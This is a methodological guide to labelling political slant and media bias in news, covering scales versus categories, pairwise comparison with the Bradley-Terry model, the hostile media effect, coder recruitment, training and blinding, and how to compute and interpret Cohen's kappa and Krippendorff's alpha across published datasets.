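Many uses of a score end in a yes-or-no decision, such as whether an editor should read an article again before publication, so somebody has to set a cutoff. Annotators who assign categories make that judgment after reading the article, and can consider things a number leaves out. When they assign degrees instead, the cutoff is often set by an analyst who hasn't read the article.

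Categories can also include answers that don't fit on a scale, such as "not political", "hostile to both parties" or "can't tell". Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments*, asked 22 language models to place statements from a British debate programme between 0 (left) and 100 (right), or to answer "NA" if a statement had no political content. Some models gave a political score to remarks like "I agree".

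Using fewer categories doesn't guarantee agreement, though. Robinson and colleagues also had three people label each of 1,000 statements as political or not, and all three gave the same answer for only 48.5 percent of them.

### The case for degrees

The main argument for degrees is that scores can be converted into categories later, but not the reverse. A newsroom that wants to check only extreme articles and a researcher who wants to study mild slant can set different cutoffs on the same scores. If coders had answered only "biased" or "not biased", both would have to use the coders' cutoff.

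Cut points put nearly identical scores in different categories and scores that are far apart in the same one. On AllSides' scale, outlets at 0.99 and 1.00 get different labels, while outlets at 1.00 and 2.99 get the same one. In *Knowing Which, Not How Much*, Attia and Chudziak (2026) divided the share of a party's manifesto that concerned a given issue into four levels, with cuts at 1, 5 and 10 percent. Shares of 4.9 and 5.1 percent fall into different levels, while 11 and 40 percent fall into the same one. Attia and Chudziak call this "deliberately lossy" and accept the loss because the levels let them mark an answer simply as right or wrong.

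Labels near a cut point are also unstable. Suppose the centre category ends at 1 and ratings have random errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3. An outlet whose true score is 0.9 has a 37 percent chance of landing outside the centre, while an outlet at 0 has less than one chance in a thousand. If the service rates the first outlet every year, its label could change several times in a decade even if its news stayed the same.

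Small but steady differences can disappear too. If "centre" ran from −0.25 to 0.25, all 15 outlets in Budak and colleagues' study would be centrist, including Daily Kos and Breitbart. Categories preserve more of these differences when a project applies them to individual articles and counts the articles in each category. A mild lean to the left is still visible in *The New York Times*, where 20 percent of reports lean left and 10 percent lean right. But a count like this gives a faintly slanted report the same weight as an extreme one.

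It usually makes sense to have coders rate the degree of slant and to publish a category with the score beside it. If coders can't use the scale consistently, a project is better off giving them fewer options.

### Turning choices into a scale

Coders can also avoid numbers by reading two texts and choosing the more slanted one. Researchers have long found that people are more consistent when they compare things than when they rate them one at a time. A coder who is unsure whether the budget report deserves +1 or +2 may still be confident that it leans further right than a news agency's report. In *A Pairwise Comparison Framework for Fast, Flexible, and Reliable Human Coding*, Carlson and Montgomery (2017) developed a way to collect such choices about political texts from online workers, and tested it on US Senate campaign advertisements and State Department reports on human rights.

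To get from choices to scores, most studies use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each text a score *θ* and assumes that coders choose text *i* over text *j* with probability

*P*(*i* over *j*) = exp(*θ*ᵢ) / (exp(*θ*ᵢ) + exp(*θ*ⱼ))

A computer then finds the scores that make the coders' actual choices most likely. Suppose coders judge which of two texts leans further right, and they pick A over B 73 percent of the time and B over C equally often. A gap of 1 between two scores gives a probability of exp(1) / (exp(1) + 1), or 0.73, so the scores could be 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. The model predicts that coders will pick A over C 88 percent of the time, even if nobody has compared them.

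The distances on this scale depend on how consistently coders choose. If two reports are identical except that one adds the word "rightly", almost every coder will pick the same one, and the model will put them far apart although the difference in slant is tiny.

The model also assumes that slant varies along a single dimension. If coders usually pick article A over B, B over C and C over A, no set of scores can fit their choices. This can happen when articles are slanted in different ways and each comparison draws attention to a different kind of slant. If each majority were 73 percent, the model would give the three articles equal scores and predict an even split for every pair.

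The scores also don't show which texts are neutral, because adding 10 to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Researchers who need a zero point have to include some texts whose positions they have already settled.

The other drawback is the number of pairs, which is *n*(*n* − 1) / 2 for *n* texts. Budak and colleagues' 10,502 articles would make about 55 million. Not every pair needs to be compared. Haak and Schaer (2025) looked for cheaper methods in *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* by simulating judges who made mistakes, especially on close calls. For 1,000 texts, 12,000 comparisons produced a ranking that correlated at 0.92 with the true order. Having the judges rank ten texts at a time, in three rounds, gave a correlation of 0.93 at about an eighth of the cost.

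### Direct scores against pairwise choices

Pairwise comparison has a smaller advantage over direct scoring for language models than research on people would suggest. Licht and colleagues tested both methods on three sets of political texts, measuring fear of immigration, negativity in campaign advertisements, and grandstanding in congressional hearings. Pairwise choices produced better scores than asking a model for a number. But direct scores were as good or better when the researchers averaged the possible numbers, weighting each by the probability the model gave it. If a model gives 6 a probability of 0.6 and 7 a probability of 0.4, for example, the score is 6.4 instead of 6.

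With the largest Qwen model and five worked examples in the prompt, these weighted scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.92 for negativity and 0.66 for grandstanding, compared with 0.87 and 0.56 for pairwise comparisons. The reference scores came from people's pairwise choices, so if anything the test should have favoured pairwise comparisons. Weighting isn't always possible, because many commercial models provide few or none of the probabilities it requires.

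Haak and Schaer found almost no difference between direct labeling and ranking on biased wording. When GPT-5-mini labeled the sentences in BABE directly, the F1 score was 0.79. Having it rank the sentences in groups, then converting the rankings to scores with the Bradley-Terry model, gave 0.81. On Reddit posts that people had graded from supportive to discriminatory, direct scoring did very slightly better, with a correlation of 0.542 against 0.537 for ranking.

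Attia and Chudziak found a much larger gap, but on a different task. They asked seven models how much Japanese and South Korean party manifestos emphasized various issues, without supplying the manifestos. When the models had to pick which of four parties emphasized an issue most, they were right 58 percent of the time, and always naming the same party would have scored 22 percent. When they had to place one party on a four-level scale, they were right 22 percent of the time, and always giving the lowest level would have scored 38 percent. Accuracy rose to 96 percent once the prompt included the correct levels, so the models could use the scale but lacked the facts. A coder who has the article needs such facts less, so the result is only weak evidence against direct scores for news.

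The study by Robinson and colleagues comes closest to political slant. They showed people 934 pairs drawn from 100 political statements from the debate programme. Some people chose the more left-wing statement and others the more right-wing one, and the rankings from the two groups agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.89. Rankings based on single models' direct scores agreed less well with the combined human ranking, at 0.52 to 0.80. Robinson and colleagues conclude that comparing is easier than labelling, because people's labels of statements as political or not had an alpha of only 0.31. But those labels answered a different question, and the 0.89 compares rankings that pool many people's choices. Individual choices were much less consistent. Three people judged each pair under each wording, and all three agreed on only 28 percent of pairs when asked which statement was more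 left-wing and 22 percent when asked which was more right-wing.

None of these studies compared the two methods on the left-right slant of news articles, but there is some evidence that direct ratings of news preserve order fairly well. When Braghieri and colleagues' two experts each gave the articles in a pair different scores, they put them in the same order 78 percent of the time.

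## Choosing, blinding and training the coders

People who take sides on an issue tend to think that news about it is biased against their side. Psychologists call this the hostile media effect. Because of it, two coders who support different sides may label the same article differently, even if they use the same definition and scale.

### The hostile media effect

In September 1982, after Israeli troops moved into West Beirut, Lebanese militiamen killed civilians in the refugee camps of Sabra and Chatila. American television devoted much of its coverage to whether Israel was responsible. For *The Hostile Media Phenomenon*, Vallone, Ross and Lepper (1985) showed 144 Stanford University students six segments of this coverage, totalling 36 minutes. Of the students, 68 described themselves as pro-Israeli, 27 as pro-Arab and 49 as neutral or mixed. The students then rated the coverage from 1 (strongly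 biased against Israel) to 9 (strongly biased in its favour), where 5 meant fair.

| Average answer | Pro-Israeli | Neutral | Pro-Arab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of Israel, from 1 to 9 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| References to Israel that were favourable | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| References to Israel that were unfavourable | 57% | 54% | 26% |
| Neutral viewers who would become more negative towards Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |

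Vallone and colleagues found two separate causes. The two sides remembered different content, as their estimates of favourable and unfavourable references show. They also seem to have judged content by different standards, since the gap in ratings remained after the researchers adjusted for what each student thought the programmes contained. Someone who believes that nearly all the evidence supports one side will think an even split is unfair. Asking coders to mark the passages behind their ratings might reduce the differences in memory, but it wouldn't do much about the differences in standards.

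On both sides, the students who said they knew more about the conflict saw more bias against their own side. They also tended to care more about it, so it's hard to tell whether knowing more or caring more made the difference. Either way, a test of political knowledge, like the one Budak and colleagues gave their judges, won't necessarily select impartial coders.

The effect doesn't always appear. After the 1980 US presidential election, the same researchers asked supporters of Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan to rate particular articles and found no general tendency to see hostile bias. Few of these people had strong feelings about either candidate, and most had lost interest in the election.

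Later research has mostly confirmed the effect. Perloff's review of 30 years of work describes scores of experiments and surveys that extended the original finding to other subjects. Krismer (2020), in *The Hostile Media Effect*, combined 46 results from 23 studies and found that the two sides' ratings differed by an average of 0.67 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.42 to 0.93. If ratings follow a bell curve, two people drawn at random from opposite sides would differ in the expected direction about 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if their views made no difference. An earlier analysis by Hansen and Kim found a correlation of 0.296, equivalent to about 0.62 standard deviations. Krismer criticises their methods, but the two estimates are close.

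Krismer also distinguishes two forms of the effect. In the absolute form, each side thinks a neutral report favours the other. In the relative form, both sides agree on which way a slanted report leans, but each sees it as less favourable to itself than the other side does. For example, a Republican coder might give an article +1 and a Democratic coder +3. A scale with only "left", "centre" and "right" would hide this difference.

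### Do coders' politics change their labels?

Most projects ask coders a narrower question than whether the news is fair, such as what position a party takes in a sentence. Van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues (2025), in *Whose truth is it anyway?*, tested whether political beliefs affect answers to that question. They recruited 2,000 people in the Netherlands and 2,000 in the United States.

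Participants read sentences on four issues. The researchers randomly varied whether a sentence named the party or called it "X", and whether it stated a clear position. In the clear American sentence on immigration, Republicans say it should be made more difficult. In the ambiguous one, they say only that many immigrants are crossing the border. Participants could answer "in favor", "against", "no stance" or "don't know". The researchers then calculated how far each participant was from the party on an 11-point left-right scale.

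This distance made almost no difference to whether people identified the party's position correctly. The coefficient was 0.002, or a fifth of a percentage point for each unit of distance, and was only borderline significant, in the Netherlands. Van der Velden and colleagues write in their summary that ideology can interfere with coders' judgement, a stronger claim than this result supports.

They did find small effects for ambiguous sentences. Under strict scoring, where "no stance" was the only correct answer, Dutch participants far from the party were right about 40 percent of the time and those close to it about 30 percent. In the United States, accuracy fell by about 5 percentage points with distance, but only under a more lenient scoring rule that the researchers hadn't planned in advance. Since the two effects go in opposite directions, they are weak evidence of a general political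 bias among coders.

*Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, the 2026 experiment with 24 definitions of bias, had a similar result. After accounting for the definition, the effect of coders' political orientation was within 0.10 points on a six-point scale. It is hard to explain why both studies found such a small effect when the hostile media effect is so well established.

Part of the explanation is that the tasks differed. If a sentence says immigration should be more difficult, a coder can identify its position from the wording without deciding whether it is fair. The students who watched the Beirut coverage had to compare it with what they thought it should have been.

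The researchers in the 2026 experiment did ask about bias, but not about its direction, so opposite reactions could have cancelled out. Suppose conservatives rate articles from left-leaning outlets 4 and those from right-leaning outlets 3, while liberals do the reverse. With equal numbers of each kind of article, both groups average 3.5, and political orientation appears to have no effect. The researchers balanced their articles across left, centre and right outlets, so this could have happened. It also isn't clear whether the limit of 0.10 covers the whole range of political views or each step on the eight-point scale that measured them. If it's each step, people at opposite ends could differ by up to 0.7 points.

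The samples differed too. Vallone and colleagues recruited members of pro-Arab and pro-Israeli student associations within weeks of the massacre. The 2026 experiment used paid online participants, who read six articles on various subjects and may not have cared much about most of them.

Coders' politics probably matter little when the answer is clear from the text, and more when coders have to judge fairness on a subject they care about. None of these studies tested this directly, which would mean giving committed partisans a fixed definition and asking them which side each article favours.

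### Whom to recruit

Projects have four main options, which they can combine.

| Coders | Whose judgement the labels record | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | That of whoever signs up | Many opinions at low cost | Carelessness, and a political majority nobody chose |
| Trained experts | That of people taught a particular rule | Consistency | Everyone may learn the trainer's mistakes |
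| A politically balanced panel | The midpoint between the chosen sides | Opposite reactions tend to cancel out | The project has to decide which sides count |
| People screened as neutral | That of people the interviewer considers neutral | Fewer strong loyalties | Neutrality is hard to verify |

*MBIC* recruited 784 crowd workers in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) and gave each of them 20 sentences, so that ten people saw each of its 1,700 sentences. It also recorded the workers' age, gender, education, command of English, news habits and politics. Agreement on whether a sentence was biased was only 0.21 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two coders, and 149 sentences had no majority either way.

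Workers with similar politics agreed more with each other, especially if they were liberal. This suggests that politics affected the labels, although the workers had instructions to set their preferences aside. Liberals were also the largest group, so their shared reading had the most influence on the majority vote. Because *MBIC* published the workers' characteristics, other researchers can recalculate the labels, giving each political group equal weight.

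The payments may also have affected the labels. Workers got a small bonus for each word they marked that someone else also marked, and a small penalty for each word only they had marked. This discourages careless answers, but it also rewards workers for guessing what others will mark and penalizes a worker who is the only one to spot a subtly loaded word.

A balanced panel deals with coders' politics more directly. Suppose a coder's rating is *m* + *bp*, where *p* is −1 for one side and +1 for the other, *m* is the midpoint between the sides and *b* is half the gap between them. The panel's average is then *m* plus *b* times the average of *p*. In the Beirut study, *m* was 4.8 and *b* was 1.9. A panel of seven pro-Israeli and three pro-Arab students would have averaged about 4.0, which would suggest bias against Israel. Three pro-Israeli and seven pro-Arab students would have averaged about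 5.6, which would suggest bias in its favour. Five of each would have averaged 4.8.

That last figure is close to 5, but it only shows where complaints from the two sides balance, not that the coverage was fair. Using it as the label makes that balance the project's definition of neutral. The panel also has to be balanced on the issue being covered, because five Republicans and five Democrats might all support the same side in a foreign war.

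Recruiting coders with opposing politics also rules out shared politics as an explanation for their agreement. *You Are What You Read* (Trivedi, Mahor and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier dataset of 1,388 Hindi news articles. Two native speakers with opposing political leanings labelled each article as for, against or neutral towards India's ruling party, the BJP, and a third person settled disagreements. The two had a kappa of 0.65, which is impressive given their political differences.

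Trivedi and colleagues took the opposite approach for their own dataset of 448 Hindi political articles and looked for coders with no political leaning. They interviewed candidates in person and had each label ten trial articles, which they then discussed. The 14 people they chose included students, professionals and professors. Three coders labelled each article, and their agreement on whether it was biased had a kappa of 0.81.

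This is higher than the 0.65 for the opposing pair, but the questions were different. Coders in the new dataset said whether an article contained selection, framing, omission or clickbait bias, and did not have to say which party it favoured. Using trial articles to choose coders may also have raised agreement, by favouring applicants who already saw bias the way the researchers did. But the coders wrote down a reason for each label, so others can examine their reasoning.

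Interviews are a weak test of neutrality because candidates may not recognise their own leanings. In the Beirut study, the neutral students answered more like the pro-Israeli students on every question. Vallone and colleagues advise against concluding from this that the pro-Israeli students were right, because American opinion generally favoured Israel and students who called themselves neutral may have been more pro-Israeli than they realised. Only the less knowledgeable neutral students shared the pro-Israeli students' view that the coverage was biased against Israel. The more knowledgeable ones were about midway between the two sides. A project that screens out everyone with strong opinions might therefore select coders who know too little about the subject, and their labels could lean towards whatever view is common where they live.

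### What training changes

Spinde, Krieger and colleagues (2021), in *Towards A Reliable Ground-Truth For Biased Language Detection*, asked whether the platform had caused the low agreement in *MBIC*. They had workers on Prolific, another recruitment website, relabel 100 of the *MBIC* sentences. Then they gave all 1,700 sentences to two coders who worked on media bias and had detailed instructions.

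| Coders | Sentences | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| MTurk workers | 100 | 0.101 |
| Prolific workers | 100 | 0.144 |
| Two trained coders | 1,700 | 0.419 |

Changing the platform made little difference to agreement, but training seems to have raised it substantially. The fairest comparison is with the MTurk workers' alpha of 0.21 on all 1,700 sentences, which means agreement roughly doubled rather than quadrupled. But the two trained coders were also colleagues in the same field and may have had similar ideas about bias before they read the instructions.

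Spinde, Plank and colleagues hired master's students with high grades to label BABE, a later and larger dataset (*Neural Media Bias Detection Using Distant Supervision With BABE*, 2021). They called students experts if they had at least six months' experience with media bias and enough training to identify biased wording reliably and take a neutral viewpoint. Eight of these experts labelled the 1,700 *MBIC* sentences, and five of them labelled another 2,000. Each labelled about 40 sentences an hour and earned €15 an hour, and the labelling cost roughly €10,000 in total.

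During each coder's first three weeks, the group met weekly to discuss the labels. Coders handed in their work before each meeting so that they couldn't copy one another, and then had to explain their decisions. The researchers kept labels only if the coder could justify them, and discarded the work of one coder who couldn't. They revised the instructions several times after these discussions.

On the original 1,700 sentences, the trained coders had an alpha of 0.39, compared with 0.21 for the crowd. By majority vote, they labelled 44 percent of the sentences biased, compared with 60 percent for the crowd. The trained coders also marked fewer than half as many words.

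Experience may also affect agreement. In *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (2026), three researchers with experience of labelling media bias marked biased words in a set of statements. The two most experienced reached an alpha of 0.61, but one pair is too few to show whether experience was the cause. Even this group often disagreed. All three marked 119 words, while only two marked another 97, which then went to a discussion.

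### Closer to the truth or to the trainer?

Higher agreement doesn't show that trained coders are more accurate, since they would also agree if a trainer told them to label every sentence containing an adjective as biased. Much of what the BABE team did would raise agreement even if the trainers were wrong, including holding group discussions and removing a coder who couldn't justify their labels.

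The drop from 60 to 44 percent suggests that training did more than prevent careless mistakes. If the crowd had mislabelled biased and neutral sentences at the same rate, correcting those mistakes would have raised the share labelled biased above 60 percent. The trained coders probably applied a stricter standard. That could be an improvement, since their instructions told them to separate biased wording from merely polarizing language, and untrained workers may have confused the two. But the trained coders could also have learned to overlook wording that bothers ordinary readers. Spinde and colleagues say they can't guarantee that their experts are neutral, although they assume that experts can largely set their politics aside.

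Two tests would help to settle this. In the first, two trainers with opposing politics teach separate groups of coders from the same written definition. If coders agree as well across groups as within them, the definition is probably responsible, and if they don't, the trainers probably are. The second test includes pairs of sentences that are identical except that an editor has replaced a neutral word with a loaded one, so that coders have something definite to find. BABE's published agreement figures can't substitute for either test.

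How much this matters depends on what the labels are for. Van der Velden and colleagues distinguish research on the people who produce a text from research on its audience. A study that compares outlets needs all coders to apply the same rule, so extensive training makes sense, and the trainer's view is acceptable if it is written down and defensible. A study of how the public perceives news should avoid such training, because it would remove the differences the study is meant to measure. Labels from BABE therefore suit a detector of loaded wording better than a claim about what readers consider biased.

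### Hiding the outlet

Blinding means hiding the outlet's name from coders so that they rate the article rather than the outlet's reputation. It is sensible and takes little effort, although it may not always change the ratings much. Budak and colleagues got similar ratings with and without the name. AllSides routinely removes branding from its blind surveys.

Removing the name doesn't always hide the outlet. An interviewee may have "told Fox News" something, and regular readers may recognise a columnist, a running story or a style of headline. Baly and colleagues' language model could usually identify the outlet even without names. People are unlikely to do as well, but the result shows that many clues remain. Single sentences reveal less. *MBIC* showed its workers shuffled sentences from different outlets with no other information, though this also removed context.

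A project can check its blinding by asking coders to guess the outlet after they have rated each article. If coders who guess correctly rate articles differently from those who don't, the outlet's reputation may be affecting the results.

Coders also take clues from party names. Van der Velden and colleagues cite Austrian research which found that coders interpret sentences using what they already believe about the party. The same sentence about immigration can look supportive from a left-wing party and hostile from a right-wing one. In their own experiment, replacing the party's name with "X" didn't reduce the effect of ideological distance in either country, perhaps because there was so little to reduce. Hiding the name did help with ambiguous sentences, which lowered the share of correct answers by about 45 percentage points when people saw the name but by only 30 when they didn't. This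 comparison wasn't planned in advance, so it needs repeating.

Coders who measure political slant usually have to know which parties an article is about, so hiding the parties isn't practical. A project could instead vary which party coders believe is involved. The invented budget report names no party, so the project could tell half its coders that Republicans wrote the budget and the other half that Democrats did. Coders would then rate whether the report favours the budget's supporters. Any consistent difference between the two halves' ratings would come from the party label, since the text is the same.

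Even perfect blinding does not remove coders' own opinions. A coder who strongly supports a tax cut can find a budget report unfair without knowing who published it.

### A protocol for choosing coders

1. Decide whose judgement the labels should record. To compare outlets, train coders to apply one written rule. To learn what the public thinks, recruit people who resemble the public and give them little training.
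2. Before coding starts, ask coders about their politics, their knowledge of the main subjects and how strongly they feel about them. Publish the answers with the labels, without names.
3. Balance the sides on every article. A balanced team can still assign three conservatives to one article and three liberals to the next.
4. Train coders with borderline examples, and have people with different politics review the training material.
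5. Have coders submit their labels before they discuss them, and keep the original labels as well as the revised ones.
6. Remove outlet names, bylines, logos and references to the outlet in the text. Ask coders to guess the outlet afterwards.
7. Compare left-leaning and right-leaning coders separately on articles from left-leaning and right-leaning outlets, because an overall average can hide opposite reactions.
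8. Set the rules for dropping a coder in advance. Failing attention checks is a good reason, but disagreeing with the others is not.

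## Computing agreement between coders

Coders who label the same articles separately will disagree on some of them. An agreement coefficient summarizes how much they agree in a single number, which dataset makers usually publish as evidence that their labels are sound.

The obvious measure of agreement is the percentage of items that both coders labelled the same way, but it can be high even when the coders label at random. Suppose two coders each mark a random 5 percent of sentences as biased. The chance that both leave a given sentence unmarked is 0.95 × 0.95, and the chance that both mark it is 0.05 × 0.05, so they will agree on 90.5 percent of sentences on average.

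Percent agreement also depends on how many answers coders can choose from. In *Crossing the Aisle* (2023), students judged the politics of news articles about the same story. Two students agreed 90 percent of the time on how the articles compared, and 84 percent of the time on where each article stood by itself. The paper treats the gap as a sign that coders benefit from seeing a story's articles together. That may be right, but comparing articles also probably leaves fewer possible answers. Guessing would produce 50 percent agreement if the comparison had two equally common answers, and 20 percent if the other question had five. On both questions, the students' agreement would then be 80 percent of the way from chance to perfect.

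### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa measures that distance:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of items on which two coders agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Multiplying the two coders' rates of using each category and adding the products gives *p*ₑ. For the coders who mark sentences at random, *p*ₒ and *p*ₑ are both 0.905, so kappa is 0.

The Brazilian dataset FactNews is a good example because its makers published every combination of labels. In *Predicting Sentence-Level Factuality of News and Bias of Media Outlets*, Vargas, Jaidka and colleagues (2023) took 100 news stories, each covered by three newspapers, and split the articles into 6,191 sentences. A linguist who specialises in media bias and a computer scientist who doesn't labelled each sentence as factual, biased or a quotation.

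| Linguist's label | Computer scientist: factual | Computer scientist: biased | Computer scientist: quotation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 4,211 | 27 | 7 | 4,245 |
| Biased | 284 | 261 | 1 | 546 |
| Quotation | 138 | 6 | 1,256 | 1,400 |
| Total | 4,633 | 294 | 1,264 | 6,191 |

1. The coders agreed on 4,211 + 261 + 1,256 = 5,728 sentences, so *p*ₒ is 0.925.
2. The linguist called 68.6 percent of sentences factual and the computer scientist 74.8 percent, which gives 0.513 for chance agreement on that category. The same calculation gives 0.004 for biased sentences and 0.046 for quotations, so *p*ₑ is about 0.563.
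3. Kappa is (0.925 − 0.563) / (1 − 0.563), or about 0.83.

This looks excellent, but most people who use FactNews will want to know how well the coders agreed about bias. To measure that, we can merge "factual" and "quotation" into one category. Both coders labelled 261 sentences biased and 5,612 not biased, and they disagreed on 318. Agreement rises to 94.9 percent, but kappa falls to 0.60, because two coders who use the label "biased" this rarely would agree 87.3 percent of the time by chance.

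The quotations raised the overall figure because coders can usually recognize them by their quotation marks. Kappa is 0.93 for separating quotations from everything else, but 0.59 for choosing between factual and biased among the sentences that neither coder called a quotation. A project can therefore raise its published agreement by adding an easy category, even if its coders get no better at the hard distinction.

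The table also shows that the linguist flagged 546 sentences as biased and the computer scientist only 294, of which the linguist had also flagged 261. They seem to have largely agreed on which sentences were most biased but differed on how biased a sentence had to be before they flagged it. Even if the linguist's 546 had included all 294, kappa would have reached only 0.68. Because a single coefficient can't show whether coders use different thresholds or judge bias by different criteria, it helps to publish the whole table.

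### Krippendorff's alpha

Kappa counts every disagreement as equally serious. This is a drawback for political slant, where "left" against "right" is a bigger disagreement than "left" against "centre". It also compares only two coders at a time. Krippendorff's alpha allows for the size of disagreements, works with any number of coders, and doesn't require every coder to label every item. It is

*α* = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

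where *D*ₒ is the average distance between two labels for the same item, and *D*ₑ is the average distance between two labels drawn at random from all the items. In full,

*D*ₒ = Σ *o*(*c*, *k*) *δ*²(*c*, *k*) / *n*

*D*ₑ = Σ *n*(*c*) *n*(*k*) *δ*²(*c*, *k*) / (*n*(*n* − 1))

Both sums run over all pairs of categories *c* and *k*. There are *n* labels, of which *n*(*c*) are in category *c*. The term *o*(*c*, *k*) counts how often *c* and *k* occur together on one item. Each pair from an item with *m* labels counts as 1 / (*m* − 1), so that items with many coders don't dominate.

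The researcher chooses the distance function, *δ*². The nominal version is 0 for identical labels and 1 for different ones. The interval version is (*c* − *k*)², where *c* and *k* are the numerical values of the two labels. If left is −1, centre is 0 and right is +1, the distance from left to centre is 1 and from left to right is 4. An ordinal version uses only the order of the categories and how often coders used them, so it doesn't assume the categories are equally spaced.

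Suppose two projects each have two coders and 20 articles.

| | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Both coders say left | 5 | 4 |
| Both say centre | 6 | 8 |
| Both say right | 5 | 4 |
| One says centre, the other left or right (two of each) | 4 | 0 |
| One says left, the other right | 0 | 4 |
| Percentage agreement | 80 | 80 |
| Alpha, nominal | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Alpha, interval | 0.84 | 0.35 |

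Each project has 12 left, 16 centre and 12 right labels in total, so both have the same *D*ₑ, which is 1.23 in the interval version. Project A has four disagreements of size 1 across 20 articles, so *D*ₒ is 0.2 and alpha is 1 − 0.2 / 1.23. Project B has four of size 4, so *D*ₒ is 0.8. Only the interval figure reflects that Project B's coders contradict each other about direction on a fifth of the articles.

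The choice of coefficient could matter for a real dataset of Bangla news. In *Read Between the Lines*, Lia, Dipta and colleagues (2025) had two people label 200 articles as leaning towards the government, critical of it or neutral. The two coders agreed on 73.5 percent of the articles, with a kappa of 0.57. Most of their disagreements were between "neutral" and one of the two sides. If all their disagreements were of this kind, and they used each category about as often as it appears in the final labels, an interval alpha would be about 0.76.

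The scale should determine the choice of distance. *Misleading through Inconsistency* (2025), a study of contradictions between political statements, used an ordinal distance for five ordered classes and a nominal one when it merged them into three unordered classes. Researchers should choose the distance before they see the results, since Project A could otherwise pick 0.84 over 0.70.

### Published figures

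Agreement on bias labels varies widely between datasets. Spinde and colleagues cite an earlier dataset with an alpha of −0.05, slightly worse than chance. Trivedi and colleagues list a kappa of 0.90 for a set of 1,329 Telugu articles labelled for bias towards one of five parties or none.

Agreement on Chinese-language news falls in between. Lin, Li and Wong (2023), in *Data-Augmented and Retrieval-Augmented Context Enrichment in Chinese Media Bias Detection*, collected 300 articles about COVID-19 from Hong Kong, Taiwan and Singapore. Coders with a journalism background marked biased wording and biased choice of information. Kappa was 0.59 for these broad types, 0.50 for four kinds of biased wording, such as exaggeration and stereotype, and 0.56 for three kinds of informational bias. For *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* (2025), three researchers sorted texts about the Israel-Hamas war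 into seven categories, including "unclear", with kappas of 0.65 to 0.68.

Some published figures measure agreement between people and a model rather than among people. In *The MediaSpin Dataset*, Verma and Jaidka (2024) had the language model GPT-3.5 label 78,910 edits to news headlines for 13 types of bias, and two co-authors then reviewed 509 of the labels. The paper reports "inter-annotator agreement" of 84.9 percent and a kappa of 0.67. But the reviewers agreed with the model's labels in 432 of the 509 cases, which is also 84.9 percent, so that figure seems to show how often people accepted the model's answer.

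*Neutralizing the Narrative* (2025) explains its figure more clearly. Five people judged models' bias scores for each paragraph and gave their own, and the best model matched the majority 92.5 percent of the time. This doesn't measure how often the five agreed with each other. They had also seen the models' scores and reasons, which may have influenced them. Lin and colleagues' work has a milder form of this problem. Their coders scored 0.89 on F1 against final labels that an expert made by checking the coders' work.

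| Source | Unit | Choices | Who is compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Visual Indicators* | Word | Biased or not | Three experienced coders | Alpha 0.47 |
| Spinde and colleagues (BABE) | Sentence | Biased or not | Eight trained coders; five on the larger set | Alpha 0.39; 0.40 |
| Vargas and colleagues | Sentence | Factual, biased or quotation | A specialist and a non-specialist | Kappa 0.83 (biased against the rest, 0.60) |
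| Lin and colleagues | Sentence | Biased wording, informational bias or neither | At least two trained coders | Kappa 0.59 |
| Trivedi and colleagues | Article | Biased or not | Three coders from a team of 14 | Kappa 0.81 |
| Lia and colleagues | Article | For the government, against it or neutral | Two native speakers | Kappa 0.57 |
| *Crossing the Aisle* | Article | Ideology compared with another article; ideology alone | Two trained students | 90%; 84% (no correction for chance) |
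| *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* | News text | Seven categories | Three researchers | Kappa 0.65 to 0.68 |
| Verma and Jaidka | Headline edit | 13 types of bias | Two reviewers and a model | Kappa 0.67 |
| *Neutralizing the Narrative* | Paragraph | Bias score | The majority of five people and a model | 92.5% (no correction for chance) |

The values in the last column should not be used to rank these datasets, because the coders answered different questions about different units, and some had seen an answer before they gave their own.

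Kappa and alpha also depend on how common bias is in the sample. Suppose two coders each label 90 percent of biased sentences and 90 percent of neutral ones correctly, and make mistakes independently. They will agree on 82 percent of sentences regardless of how many are biased. But kappa is 0.64 if half the sentences are biased and 0.25 if only 5 percent are, although the coders are equally accurate. Spinde and colleagues deliberately collected many biased sentences for BABE, and a majority of coders labelled nearly half of the dataset's sentences biased. In FactNews, only 9 percent of sentences are labelled biased in the final data. This lower share made the FactNews coders' 0.60 on bias harder to reach, though they also had whole articles to draw on.

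The choice of categories also affects agreement. Trivedi and colleagues started with nine types of bias and, after 200 articles, kept the four most common. The types they dropped included emotional bias, which they describe as especially open to interpretation. Among the four they kept, kappa was highest for clickbait (0.89), which is usually obvious from the headline, and lowest for selection bias (0.75).

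The name of a coefficient may not be enough to show how agreement was calculated. Cohen's kappa compares two coders, but Trivedi and colleagues had three per article, so their 0.81 must combine several comparisons in some way. Coders' incentives also differ between studies. The kappa of 0.21 for *MBIC*, for example, comes from crowd workers who were offered a bonus for matching each other.

### Finding out why coders disagree

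A low coefficient indicates a problem but doesn't identify its cause. The usual causes are carelessness, unclear instructions, ambiguous text and differing values, and each needs a different remedy.

Researchers can detect carelessness by showing coders some of the same articles again a few weeks later without telling them. Suppose pairs of coders agree on 75 percent of articles. If each coder repeats their own earlier label 95 percent of the time, most of the disagreement reflects stable differences between people. If coders repeat their labels only 78 percent of the time, they disagree with themselves almost as often as with each other. Careful coders can also change their minds about difficult articles, so the repeats should include some with obvious answers. Contradictions within one session are another warning sign. *Visual Indicators* excluded 12 of its 241 participants because they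 marked no biased words and then rated the statements as biased.

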